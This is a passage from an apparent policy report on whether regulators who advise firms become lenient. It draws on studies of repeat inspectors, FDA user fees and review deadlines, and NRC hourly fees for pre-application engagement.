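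Officials might also stand by earlier advice because changing course can look weak. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they stuck with something they had already invested in. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An official on a fixed salary could care about such impressions as much as anyone. But the observers were judging decision-makers in general, and the public might think less of a regulator who stood by a product that later hurt people.

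Giving advice may not create the same loyalty as investing money. Participants in Staw's experiment chose between two divisions in a single sitting. A drug reviewer may have given advice years before the application arrives, and colleagues are usually involved in both the advice and the decision.

Regulatory advice also tends to come with conditions. Suppose the kidney-drug company runs the two-year trial that FDA staff recommended, and the drug fails to protect patients' kidneys. The reviewers can reject it without contradicting their advice. It would be a harder test of their loyalty to that advice if the trial succeeded but new research showed that its design had been misleading, because rejecting the drug would then mean admitting that they had advised the company badly. None of these experiments recreated that situation. Field studies of inspectors who return to the same firms don't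 recreate it exactly either, but they involve professionals whose judgements have real consequences.

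## Studies of inspectors who return to the same firm

The FDA normally inspects medical device plants every two years, sometimes sending an investigator who has been there before and sometimes a new one. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used this variation to study 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 and 2,863 recalls of devices from the same plants. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third.

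### Why recalls are better evidence than violations

Most earlier research on repeat visits counted the violations that inspectors found. Suppose an inspector finds eight faults at a plant on the first visit and five on the second. The plant may have fixed three, or it may still have all eight and the inspector, who now trusts the managers, overlooked three. The count is five either way, but the plant that fixed nothing is more likely to ship a faulty device. Recalls help tell these cases apart because they depend on what happens to the product after the inspector leaves. In Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), Ball called recalls a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate".

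Device recalls are an imperfect measure because manufacturers start most of them themselves, and a careful company may recall products that a careless one would leave on the market. Only 80 of the recalls in the study belonged to the FDA's most serious class, so the results provide little evidence about the most dangerous failures.

Ball and colleagues also checked whether inspection results predicted later recalls. When the investigator was new to the plant, a good result was associated with a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one. When the investigator had been there before, the result no longer predicted recalls. This may be the more worrying finding, because even a strict inspection isn't much use if it can't distinguish good plants from bad ones.

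### Could the plants explain it?

The FDA did not assign investigators to plants at random. Only a plant inspected at least three times can get a third visit from the same investigator, and a plant may be inspected more often because it has problems. The statistical model therefore accounted for each plant's recent recalls, the number and type of its products, the reason for the inspection, the year, and lasting differences between companies. The online appendix to Ball and colleagues' article adds several checks. The pattern held for routine inspections and for those that followed up on compliance problems. It also held after accounting for lasting differences between investigators, so a few careless investigators who kept returning to the same plants can't explain it. Neither recent recalls nor the previous inspection's result predicted whether a plant would get a familiar investigator.

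These checks make it less likely that differences between plants explain the results, but the model compared companies rather than individual plants, and one company can own both a good plant and a bad one. The 57% figure also depends on just 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

The results don't support the innocent explanation for more recalls, which is that returning investigators know where to look and find hidden faults. If that were happening, we would expect them to report more serious problems. They were about as likely as new investigators to give a plant the worst of the three possible results, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of about 20% in the odds. Their verdicts also predicted recalls no better than a newcomer's. If the plants really had become riskier, the investigators weren't picking it up. Siemsen suggested in Medical Xpress that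 familiarity may let a plant relax its standards.

The order of visits seems to matter. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and each additional consecutive visit was associated with a recall risk about 21% higher. But when an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant, the risk was about 40% lower. This doesn't fit well with the idea that knowing a plant makes an investigator worse at the job. Perhaps the colleague's visit kept the plant alert, and the returning investigator then brought useful knowledge. But there were only 423 such returns, and the FDA may have had its own reasons for arranging them.

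Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year and add $800,000 in travel costs, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). That is only about $8,000 per recall avoided, but the estimate assumes that repeat visits caused the higher recall risk.

### Fewer violations at factories and restaurants

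Western brands often pay private auditors to check that their foreign suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, conducted by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Teams reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, if any member had audited the factory before.

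This study is weaker than Ball's in one way, because it counts violations. But it compares each factory with itself at different times, which removes any lasting difference between good and bad factories. It also allows for factories' tendency to improve. A factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, whoever carried it out, and ignoring this would have made much of the drop look like an effect of familiar auditors. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff based on languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the cleaner factories.

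Who paid for the audit had a larger effect than familiarity. Audits that the supplier or its agent paid for reported 8% fewer violations than those the brand paid for, which is consistent with the Gujarat experiment. The estimated effect of familiarity may be somewhat too low, though, because a team counted as familiar even if only one member had been to the site before.

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found a bigger gap among restaurant inspectors in Florida. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They ruled out capture and thought the most likely reason was that inspectors pay closer attention the first time they see a restaurant.

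They also found that restaurants adapt to their inspector. For example, if an inspector cares most about fridge temperatures, the owner buys a better fridge, and the same inspector finds little wrong on the next visit. A new inspector then looks behind the ovens, where nobody has cleaned for a year. The first inspector wasn't lenient, and the restaurant did get safer in one respect, but that inspector's second report made the whole kitchen look better than it was. Similar adaptation could account for part of the 4% drop at the factories, since Short and colleagues couldn't tell why familiar auditors reported less.

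### People who judge their own choices

An inspector who returns to a factory has less at stake than a supervisor rating an employee they helped to hire, or a banker deciding whether to give up on a loan they made, because the inspector didn't choose or design the factory. The supervisor's ratings and the banker's decisions are real-world cases of escalation of commitment.

David Schoorman examined performance ratings for 354 clerical workers at a large public organisation in *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988). Supervisors who had taken part in hiring a worker and agreed with the choice gave that worker higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part. Supervisors who had opposed the hire gave lower ratings. Both the supporters and the opponents may have been right, though, because a supervisor who interviews someone has a chance to learn whether that person suits the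 job.

A later experiment, *Bias in performance ratings* (2008), dealt with this by controlling what people saw. In one session, 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job. In another, they rated the performance of the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or someone else. They overrated the person they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected.

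Schoorman's finding of undue harshness matters for early advice because many developers ignore what an agency tells them. In the EMA study by Hofer and colleagues, applications that had not followed the agency's advice drew about twice as many major objections as those that had. If Schoorman's pattern applied to medicines, part of that difference could come from evaluators being too hard on companies that had ignored their agency's advice. The 2008 experiment makes this somewhat less likely, though it involved rejected job candidates, who had not ignored anyone's advice.

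The banking evidence comes from Barry Staw, who ran the original escalation experiment with students. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. A bank that doubts a borrower will repay sets money aside for the loss, and writes the loan off when it no longer expects repayment. Banks did more of both after senior executives left. Setting money aside and writing off loans didn't predict that executives would leave, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks with bad loans were firing their managers.

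The result fits the idea that people are slow to admit their own loans have failed. But a new manager also has a selfish reason to recognise losses early, since the predecessor will get the blame and later results will look better by comparison. Sarkar and colleagues, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied Indian banks whose chief executives had to leave at a fixed retirement age, so the timing of the change didn't depend on the bank's performance. The new chiefs still set aside more for future losses, and they also cut lending. This is stronger evidence that a change of decision-maker changes the decision, but it doesn't show that the new decision is better. Sarkar and colleagues didn't think their findings could be explained by predecessors propping up failing borrowers. If they are right, some of the new chiefs may have been protecting themselves rather than correcting an old mistake.

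A new drug reviewer could have the same motive, since they may well face blame if the drug turns out to be dangerous but will face no blame for the years a company spent following the previous reviewer's advice.

### Officials stationed inside firms

Before the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners on site at the largest banks it supervised. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential report, and the official inquiry into the crisis later published it. One employee told him that capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job.

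That remark is often quoted, and it fits Kwak's account of regulators who come to see bankers as part of their own group. But Beim gave at least as much weight to two problems inside the New York Fed: staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the organisation valued consensus so highly that concerns were softened as they were passed up. An examiner could spot a problem, feel no loyalty to the bank, and still keep quiet. Moving examiners between banks wouldn't help much with that. The report also relies on testimony given after a disaster and has no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices, so it can't show how much difference being stationed at a bank made.

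The NRC places at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They work there full time, walk the site, watch maintenance and can enter the control room unannounced. The agency limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years, up from an earlier limit of five, and says the limit is meant to keep inspectors objective. A longer stay means fewer moves for inspectors' families and more time to use what they have learned about a complicated plant, but also more time to grow close to the people who run it.

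It isn't clear that seven years is the right limit, or that five was. In the FDA data, recall risk was already higher at an investigator's second visit, after perhaps a few days in total at the plant. A resident inspector spends more time than that on site in the first two weeks. But specialists from the NRC's regional offices also inspect the plants, and the FDA results suggest that a visit from someone else may do a lot to offset familiarity. The same trade-off applies to embedded assessors, the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

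### What experience adds

Rotation would be a bad idea if it threw away skills that inspectors need, and the supply-chain audits show that those skills are real. Short and colleagues' estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Each additional year added less. Seven extra training courses were also associated with about one more violation found per audit. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn tricks such as how to detect child labour at a factory that has sent the children home for the day.

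So experience raised the number of violations auditors found by much more than familiarity lowered it. The two are separate, because an auditor can spend five years learning to spot forged payrolls without visiting the same factory twice. In the FDA data, investigators' experience at *other* plants was also not associated with a higher recall risk, and in one version of the analysis it was associated with a slightly lower one. A regulator that rotates its staff keeps this general skill and loses only what they know about a particular site.

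That local knowledge can still be valuable. Several auditing managers said that sending back the same person made an audit quicker and cheaper. For an unusual reactor, a second reviewer might need months to learn the design.

Experienced inspectors may also report fewer problems for good reasons. Short and colleagues cite older research on government inspectors, which found that new inspectors tend to record every violation because they can't yet tell which ones are dangerous. An experienced inspector might, for example, ignore a missing signature and spend the time on a faulty valve. A newcomer's longer list therefore doesn't always mean a better inspection, which is another reason to give the recall study the most weight.

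### From inspections to early advice

Inspections most resemble pre-application engagement when an inspector returns to a plant after telling it to change something. The inspector then has to judge changes that he or she asked for, much as the FDA staff in the kidney-drug example would have to judge the two-year trial they recommended. None of these studies separates such visits from other repeat visits, so they test familiarity rather than reviewer commitment. An inspector walking around a factory also has more freedom to decide what to look at than a drug reviewer, who works with colleagues and judges written data.

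Still, two of the patterns could easily carry over. A reviewer who has already read three drafts of a trial plan may read the fourth less closely, just as Florida's inspectors seemed to pay less attention the second time. This could happen without any pride or loyalty, even when the reviewer is trying to be strict.

A developer that meets its reviewers often will also learn what they care about and fix those things first. This is usually the purpose of asking for advice, and patients benefit if the reviewers care about the right things. But the application may then look stronger than the product is, because the remaining weaknesses are the ones those reviewers tend to miss. A firm that can afford more rounds of comments will also learn more about its reviewers. Repeated contact could therefore give incumbents an advantage even if every reviewer stayed neutral.

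Ball and colleagues' method could test some of this on the EMA's records, since some of its lead evaluators had earlier advised on the same medicine. Researchers could measure, for approved medicines, how well the evaluators' objections before approval predicted later safety warnings. If only the objections of evaluators who hadn't advised on the medicine predicted warnings, that would suggest that advising had impaired the others' judgement. Former advisers lead few evaluations, though, so the test would need many years of records.

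## User fees and review deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA officials who advise a drug company, and may later judge its application, work in a programme that drug companies mostly pay for. Industry fees covered 7% of its cost in 1993. By 2024 they covered 78%, according to FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). The fees came with deadlines for the agency's decisions, and researchers have argued over whether the money or the deadlines made new drugs less safe. Their studies test the effects of money and deadlines rather than early meetings, so they give only indirect evidence on whether advising a company makes a reviewer lenient.

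### What companies pay for

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, when the FDA had too few reviewers and a long queue of applications. At a public meeting in July 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary recounted stories he had heard from that period, in which companies delivered boxes of documents by hand and could see, at the back of the warehouse, applications they had dropped off as much as a year earlier (FDA, *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization*, 2025). Under the Act, companies pay fees, the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and the agency promises to decide most applications by a fixed date. Companies had good reason to agree because a drug's patent keeps running while the FDA reviews it (Gilhooley, *Drug User Fee Reform*, 2011).

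Companies pay the FDA two main fees. In the 2025 fiscal year, these were $4.31 million for an application with clinical data and $403,889 a year for each product already on the market. The annual fees bring in 80% of the FDA's fee revenue. The agency sets each fee by dividing that fee's share of a revenue target, $1.48 billion that year, by the number of payments it expects. One more approval therefore earns the agency little or nothing in the long run, because it spreads the same target over more payments. The application fee is also the same whether or not the FDA approves the product. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, could lose a client by reporting honestly.

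Neither fee is a charge for meetings, so a start-up with nothing on the market can get the FDA's advice without paying. Established companies' annual fees help cover the cost. The NRC, by contrast, charges developers for staff time.

Before adjusting for inflation, total spending on the programme rose from $135 million in 1993 to $1.78 billion in 2024. The amount taxpayers covered grew from roughly $126 million to $390 million, but fees grew much faster.

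In return, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the filing date, and 90% of priority applications within six. Either an approval or a refusal meets the deadline. The agency also promises to hold meetings within a set time after they are requested: 30 days for urgent matters such as a stalled programme, 60 days for most milestone meetings, and 75 days for most others. It misses these meeting deadlines noticeably more often than its deadlines for deciding applications.

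| Promise (target: 90% on time) | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide priority applications for new drugs | 100% | 100% |
| Decide standard applications for new drugs | 90% | 100% |
| Schedule urgent meetings | 75% | 76% |
| Schedule most milestone meetings | 63% | 78% |
| Schedule meetings at the end of a trial phase | 74% | 82% |
| Schedule most other meetings | 75% | 86% |
| Issue minutes | 91% | 94% |

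(The years are fiscal years, and the 2024 figures leave out cases still pending that September.)

One reason may be higher demand. Companies requested about 4,700 meetings a year in 2023 and 2024, up from about 3,000 a year in the mid-2010s. The record also suggests that when staff are short of time, they put formal reviews ahead of advice.

### Faster reviews

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of that fall to the Act, mostly in its first five years.

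Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) attributed faster reviews to the extra staff. Across 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, they found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 people the FDA added. Staffing had started to rise about five years before the Act took effect. The study found no clear effect of the Act beyond that of the extra staff, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003).

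The two results conflict less than that headline suggests, because the Act paid for many of the new reviewers. The second result is also mild evidence against one version of capture, in which fees make reviewers eager to please companies. If that had happened, reviews might have sped up by more than the extra staff could explain. But a study of review speed can't show whether reviewers also lowered their standards.

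### Approvals just before a deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They reported that 14% of the drugs the FDA had approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal from the market or a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

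The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers of drugs are small enough for data errors to matter. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the percentages would be 9% and 5%, a difference that could well be due to chance.

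A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining when 1,034 new drugs were approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and ten months after 1997, and approvals bunched in the twelfth month and then moved to the tenth. Before the Act, they hadn't bunched in either month. It's hard to explain this pattern without the deadlines.

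They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 times to about 30 times. Drugs approved near a deadline also led to more safety alerts.

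Drugs approved near the deadline may have caused more trouble later because they were harder to evaluate, rather than because of the deadline. A reviewer might approve an easy drug in month seven and worry about a doubtful one until month ten. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to account for this by matching drugs on characteristics such as novelty, and by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar point in the review before the Act, when there was no deadline. The result held up, though neither check can rule out differences that the data didn't record.

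If haste caused harm, it may have done so through the label rather than the decision to approve. Staff usually settle a drug's warnings at the end of a review, and in a 2003 survey by a government inspector, some complained of rushing to finish labels. The FDA also consulted its outside advisers on a smaller share of drugs after deadlines were introduced. A late black-box warning might therefore mean that the FDA approved a good drug with a poor label. Withdrawals, which were fewer, are a clearer sign that the approval itself was a mistake.

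In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also led the agency's public criticism of the first study. The three argued that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

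Both sides had a stake in the answer, and neither has settled the question. The bunching is well established. It is plausible that it made drugs more dangerous, but the estimated effect depends on how researchers classify a small number of drugs and what they adjust for.

### Why the safety studies disagree

*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs from before and after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and found no change in the proportion that companies later withdrew. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and found that drugs reviewed faster led to more reports of serious reactions, including deaths and hospital stays.

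These findings could all be true. Suppose that before the Act, 4 of every 100 newly approved drugs were eventually withdrawn. Of every 100 approved after the Act, 30 are approved close to a deadline, and 3 of those are withdrawn, along with 1 of the other 70. The overall rate is still 4 in 100, but withdrawals are seven times as common among the near-deadline drugs. This could happen if extra staff made most reviews better while deadlines made some worse. It could also happen if the same risky drugs as before now tended to be approved near a deadline.

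The researchers also measured harm differently. Withdrawals are rare and can take years, and a drug approved in 2002 had been on sale for only about three years when Berndt and his co-authors published. A later study, which Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014) discusses, counted both withdrawals and black-box warnings and reported an increase after the Act. Reports of adverse reactions are far more numerous, so they can reveal smaller differences. But the number of reports depends on whether doctors file them and how many people take the drug, and a reported death may have had another cause.

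The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says that 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first when the Act passed, whereas about 70% are now approved first in the United States. When a drug goes on sale in Europe first, some of its dangers may come to light there before American patients take it. A faster review that brings the drug to America first could therefore lead to more adverse reactions in the United States, even if the reviewers missed nothing. Olson's study is more informative than a simple count of reactions because she adjusted for the timing of foreign launches, how widely doctors prescribed each drug, and how ill its patients were.

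Olson's other result is probably more relevant to capture. Once she accounted for review speed, user fees had little association with serious reactions. That fits the 2003 finding about staffing and suggests that any added danger came from faster reviews rather than from who paid for them.

More time or more colleagues would help a hurried reviewer avoid approving a drug that should be rejected, but a committed reviewer might need to hand the decision to someone else. None of these studies recorded whether a drug's reviewers had earlier advised its developer, or how often the two sides had met, so they can't test for reviewer commitment. They also can't show whether the Act was a mistake overall. Faster approval gets good drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and his co-authors accept that deadlines may do more good than harm.

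### A deal that expires every five years

Fees may influence the agency's leaders more than its reviewers. The FDA's power to charge fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the law requires the agency to negotiate its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. The two sides meet in private and agree on a "commitment letter", which sets out what the FDA will do with the money. The agency then sends the letter to Congress.

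The FDA's minutes of one session, on 18 December 2025, list nine officials and 13 industry representatives (FDA, 2025). Eight of the 13 came from companies, including Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Vertex, and the rest came from two trade associations. No patient group took part, but the officials summarised what patient and consumer groups had told them at a separate meeting two weeks earlier. Some of those groups had worried about new methods replacing randomised trials.

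Those separate meetings aren't very independent of industry either. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) examined the minutes of 22 of them over three rounds of renewal in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. In the most recent round, 45 of 54 attendees (83%) had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to drug companies. The most common topic across all three rounds was regulatory flexibility. A patient group with a company grant may still say exactly what its members want, and very ill people have their own reasons to want flexible rules.

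Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, read the full text of every earlier renewal law to see what they changed besides fees. They found changes to the evidence the FDA requires for approval, faster routes to approval, more industry involvement in the agency's decisions, and rules on what companies may tell doctors and on when generic drugs can enter the market. In their judgement, most of these changes favoured industry.

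The FDA describes the talks differently. Andrew Kish, who directs the office that helps to run them, told the July 2025 meeting that they involve "no discussion of policy". Both accounts can be accurate, because the negotiators write a letter about staffing, meetings and deadlines, while Congress passes a law that renews the fees and often does other things too. Members of Congress who want to change drug regulation can use the renewal bill to do it, since the FDA needs the bill to pass. According to Gilhooley, the FDA would have preferred a simple renewal in 1997 but accepted wider changes because it feared that otherwise the fees would lapse and it would have to dismiss most of its review staff.

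An industry could plausibly gain influence this way, but the texts of laws can't show how often it happened. They record what Congress changed and which bill it used, but not who asked for a change, whether Congress would have made it anyway, or whether it harmed the public. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence on all three.

The breakthrough therapy programme, part of the 2012 renewal law, helped companies, but Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that patients may have benefited too. The renewals have also tightened regulation in some ways while loosening it in others. The 2007 law, for example, strengthened the FDA's system for monitoring drugs after approval.

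A better test would compare fee renewals with the other drug laws Congress passed in the same period. If renewals favoured companies more often than the other laws did, the threat of losing the fees would be a more likely cause. Early drafts and letters could show whether companies proposed the wording and FDA officials objected to it.

During the negotiations for the 2022 renewal, companies wanted more communication with the FDA, and the agreement added two of the agency's six types of meeting. The companies that receive pre-application advice therefore help to decide how much of it the FDA offers and how much staff time it takes, as well as paying for much of it. That isn't evidence of capture, since the companies may be right that more advice leads to better trials.

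### Large firms and small ones

The application fee is now a large expense for a small company. It rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. It has nearly doubled since.

The FDA can waive the fee for a small business that is submitting its first application and has no other approved product. It can also waive or reduce fees when a company's limited resources would make them a significant barrier to innovation, or when public health requires it. A drug with official rare-disease status can also be exempt, so the company with the kidney pill might have two grounds for paying nothing.

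These rules remove much of incumbents' most obvious advantage, but only at the start. A small company that returns with a second drug for a common disease may have to pay the full $4.3 million, unless it can show the fee would be a barrier. A waiver also doesn't pay for the experts who prepare a good meeting package, or help a start-up survive the wait for a delayed meeting.

Evidence on whether large firms get faster approvals is thinner than the evidence on deadlines. Several older studies found that they do, and Carpenter tried to explain this pattern without favouritism in a 2004 model. The 2003 study of 843 applications accounted for each company's size and its payments to the FDA, as HealthDay reported, and concluded that the number of FDA staff mattered much more than where their salaries came from. That counts against the idea that companies buy speed with their fees, but a large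 company could still get faster approvals because its staff write better applications.

The 2012 study also tested for favouritism more directly. If the FDA were too trusting of companies it knew well, their drugs should have more safety problems after approval. Each earlier approval a company had was associated with about 3% higher odds of a new black-box warning, so the odds for a company with ten would be roughly a third higher than for a company with none. This association was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and earlier approvals had no clear link with withdrawals or safety alerts. The results are at most weak evidence that the FDA was lenient towards familiar firms.

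### The renewal due in 2027

The current agreement ends on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA released a proposed commitment letter for the following five years, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called it the first such deal in thirty years that is shorter, costs less and involves less hiring than the one before. If review speed depends on staff numbers, as the 2003 study found, less hiring could put reviewers under more pressure near deadlines, unless applications fall or the work gets quicker.

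FDA officials defended the letter at a public meeting in September as reflecting the administration's priorities, according to RAPS's *Graham*. Makary had told the 2025 meeting that he wanted lower fees, which would make it easier for small companies and individual inventors to apply, though his first priority was a programme that works well. He had also been touring the country to hear from drug company chief executives, and was struck most by the comment that a couple of 15-minute calls with the FDA could save a company months of guesswork.

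The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants Congress to renew the fees well before they expire. It complains that too many applications the FDA eventually approves are first turned down, often because of problems at a factory. The proposed letter would add a meeting about manufacturing three to six months before a company applies, and another after the FDA inspects the plant. The Chamber supports both meetings and an outside assessment of how the agency communicates with companies during a first review.

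Critics mostly accept that the FDA needs the money. Ziaks and her co-authors suggest that the agency help more people without industry ties take part in the public meetings. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen went further during an earlier round and told POGO, a government watchdog, that the fees had tilted the FDA towards protecting industry. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped establish the fees, told POGO that they had made the agency stronger on balance, but warned of possible "subtle biases".

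Gilhooley proposed in 2011 that fees should cover no more than half the cost of drug review. They now cover 78%, and returning to half would mean either finding about $500 million a year from taxpayers or doing without many of the reviewers. She also considered making the fees permanent, which would end the five-yearly threat of losing them. But this would also protect the programme from budget cuts that other agencies had to bear, so she thought permanent fees should remain subject to any general cut.

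## What early engagement costs at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC charges a reactor developer for almost every hour that staff spend on its design, and the bills can start years before the developer applies for a licence. Under the fee rule that took effect in August 2026, the standard rate is $337 an hour, and developers of advanced reactors can qualify for a rate of $154. By contrast, a start-up can get the FDA's advice without paying for the meeting.

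### Where the NRC's money comes from

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget by charging fees to the firms it regulates, apart from activities that Congress has excluded.

In its final fee rule for the 2026 fiscal year, the NRC (2026) put its budget at $971.5 million. After excluding $152.6 million for work such as homeland security, support for state regulators and general preparation for advanced reactors, it had about $819 million to collect in fees. It expected $188 million from service fees, which pay for work on a particular firm's application or plant, and $631 million from annual fees on licence holders. The owner of a working reactor owes $5.88 million a year, including a charge for spent fuel.

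Annual fees make up whatever service fees don't cover. If staff bill a developer for another $1 million, licence holders as a group should owe about $1 million less, and the NRC's total income stays the same. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accuses the NRC of hourly charging "with prolonged timelines that maximize fees". The fee structure weakens this complaint, because a slow review doesn't increase the agency's budget for the year. But the agency doesn't lose money when a review is slow either, and a large amount of billable work may help managers argue for more staff the next year.

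The system also gives owners of existing reactors a stake in what newcomers pay. If Congress cut developers' bills without excluding the cost from what the NRC must recover through fees, the owners would have to cover much of it. One commenter on the 2026 rule urged the NRC not to let the advanced-reactor discount raise annual fees in this way. The NRC replied that the law already excludes the overhead costs that the lower rate leaves out. Taxpayers cover those costs, which came to $19.4 million in 2026.

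### When billing starts and who gets the discount

The first high-level conversations with the NRC, including an introductory public meeting, are free. A developer can use them to learn how the process works, but not to discuss technical details or ask for feedback on, for example, its cooling system, because the NRC must charge once technical discussion of the design begins.

The discount comes from the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and took effect on 1 October 2025. It removes overhead from the hourly rate. For 2026, the standard rate divides $788.9 million of costs by 2.34 million hours of direct staff work. Pay and benefits for the staff who do that work make up only 46% of those costs. Much of the rest goes on rent, computer systems, personnel departments and other support. The reduced rate divides only the pay and benefits of direct staff in the reactor safety programme by their hours.

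Both rates went up in 2026, from $318 and $148, so an hour of pre-application advice now costs about 4% to 6% more. The standard rate rose mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff, largely after voluntary resignations, and so had fewer hours to spread its overhead over. A smaller agency can therefore cost developers more per hour. The NRC said in a press release that the 2026 rule lowers fees for prospective applicants. The rule may lower fees for formal reviews, because it caps what the NRC can charge for them, but it doesn't lower the hourly price of pre-application advice.

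To get the reduced rate before applying, a developer must submit a licensing project plan, which lists the documents the developer intends to send the NRC in preparation for an application. The reactor must also be "advanced", meaning significantly better than the commercial reactors under construction in the US in January 2019. Cheaper electricity, less waste or better built-in safety could each be enough, and fusion machines can also qualify. The NRC says it intends to apply the definition broadly.

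The discount covers only the submissions described in the developer's plan. Suppose a topical report, the kind of document whose findings a later application can rely on, takes staff 1,000 hours to review. The bill would be $154,000 if the developer had listed the report in its plan and $337,000 if it hadn't. A company with an experienced licensing manager would probably list everything and update the plan when its programme changed, but a first-time applicant might not learn about the rule until it received the bill.

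The discount for pre-applicants ends on 30 September 2030, but developers with a qualifying application under review will keep it. After that, filing a qualifying application could more than halve the hourly rate a developer pays. That is a poor incentive if early engagement is meant to stop firms from applying before they're ready.

### What 6,000 hours cost

If a developer's early engagement took 6,000 staff hours over three years, it would occupy the equivalent of about one and a third full-time reviewers for that period, since the NRC counts on about 1,481 hours of direct work a year from each full-time employee. Staff could review roughly 40 to 60 white papers in the same time.

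| | Fiscal 2025 rates | Fiscal 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hourly rate | $318 | $337 |
| Cost of 6,000 hours | $1.91 million | $2.02 million |
| Reduced hourly rate | $148 | $154 |
| Cost of 6,000 hours | $0.89 million | $0.92 million |

The formal review that follows is much larger. In the 2026 rule, the NRC set a maximum charge for each type of application, with one version at the standard rate and another at the reduced rate. If the same hours lie behind both versions, the difference between them shows how many hours the NRC allowed for. For certifying a completely new design, the caps are $33.566 million and $16.968 million, so the calculation is

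($33,566,000 − $16,968,000) / ($337 − $154) ≈ 90,700 hours

The table applies the same method to other applications.

| Application | Cap at standard rate | Cap at reduced rate | Implied staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a new design | $33.6 million | $17.0 million | 90,700 |
| Licence to build and operate, nothing approved before | $30.1 million | $14.6 million | 85,000 |
| Licence to build and operate, using a certified design | $21.0 million | $10.4 million | 58,000 |
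| Construction permit only | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | 45,500 |

The hypothetical 6,000 hours are about 7% of the time allowed for certifying a new design, or 13% of the time for a construction permit. The NRC set these caps high enough to cover a range of applications, so many reviews should take less time. Even so, early engagement seems to take fairly little time compared with the later review. If it cut the hours for the design review by a tenth, it would save more NRC time than it used.

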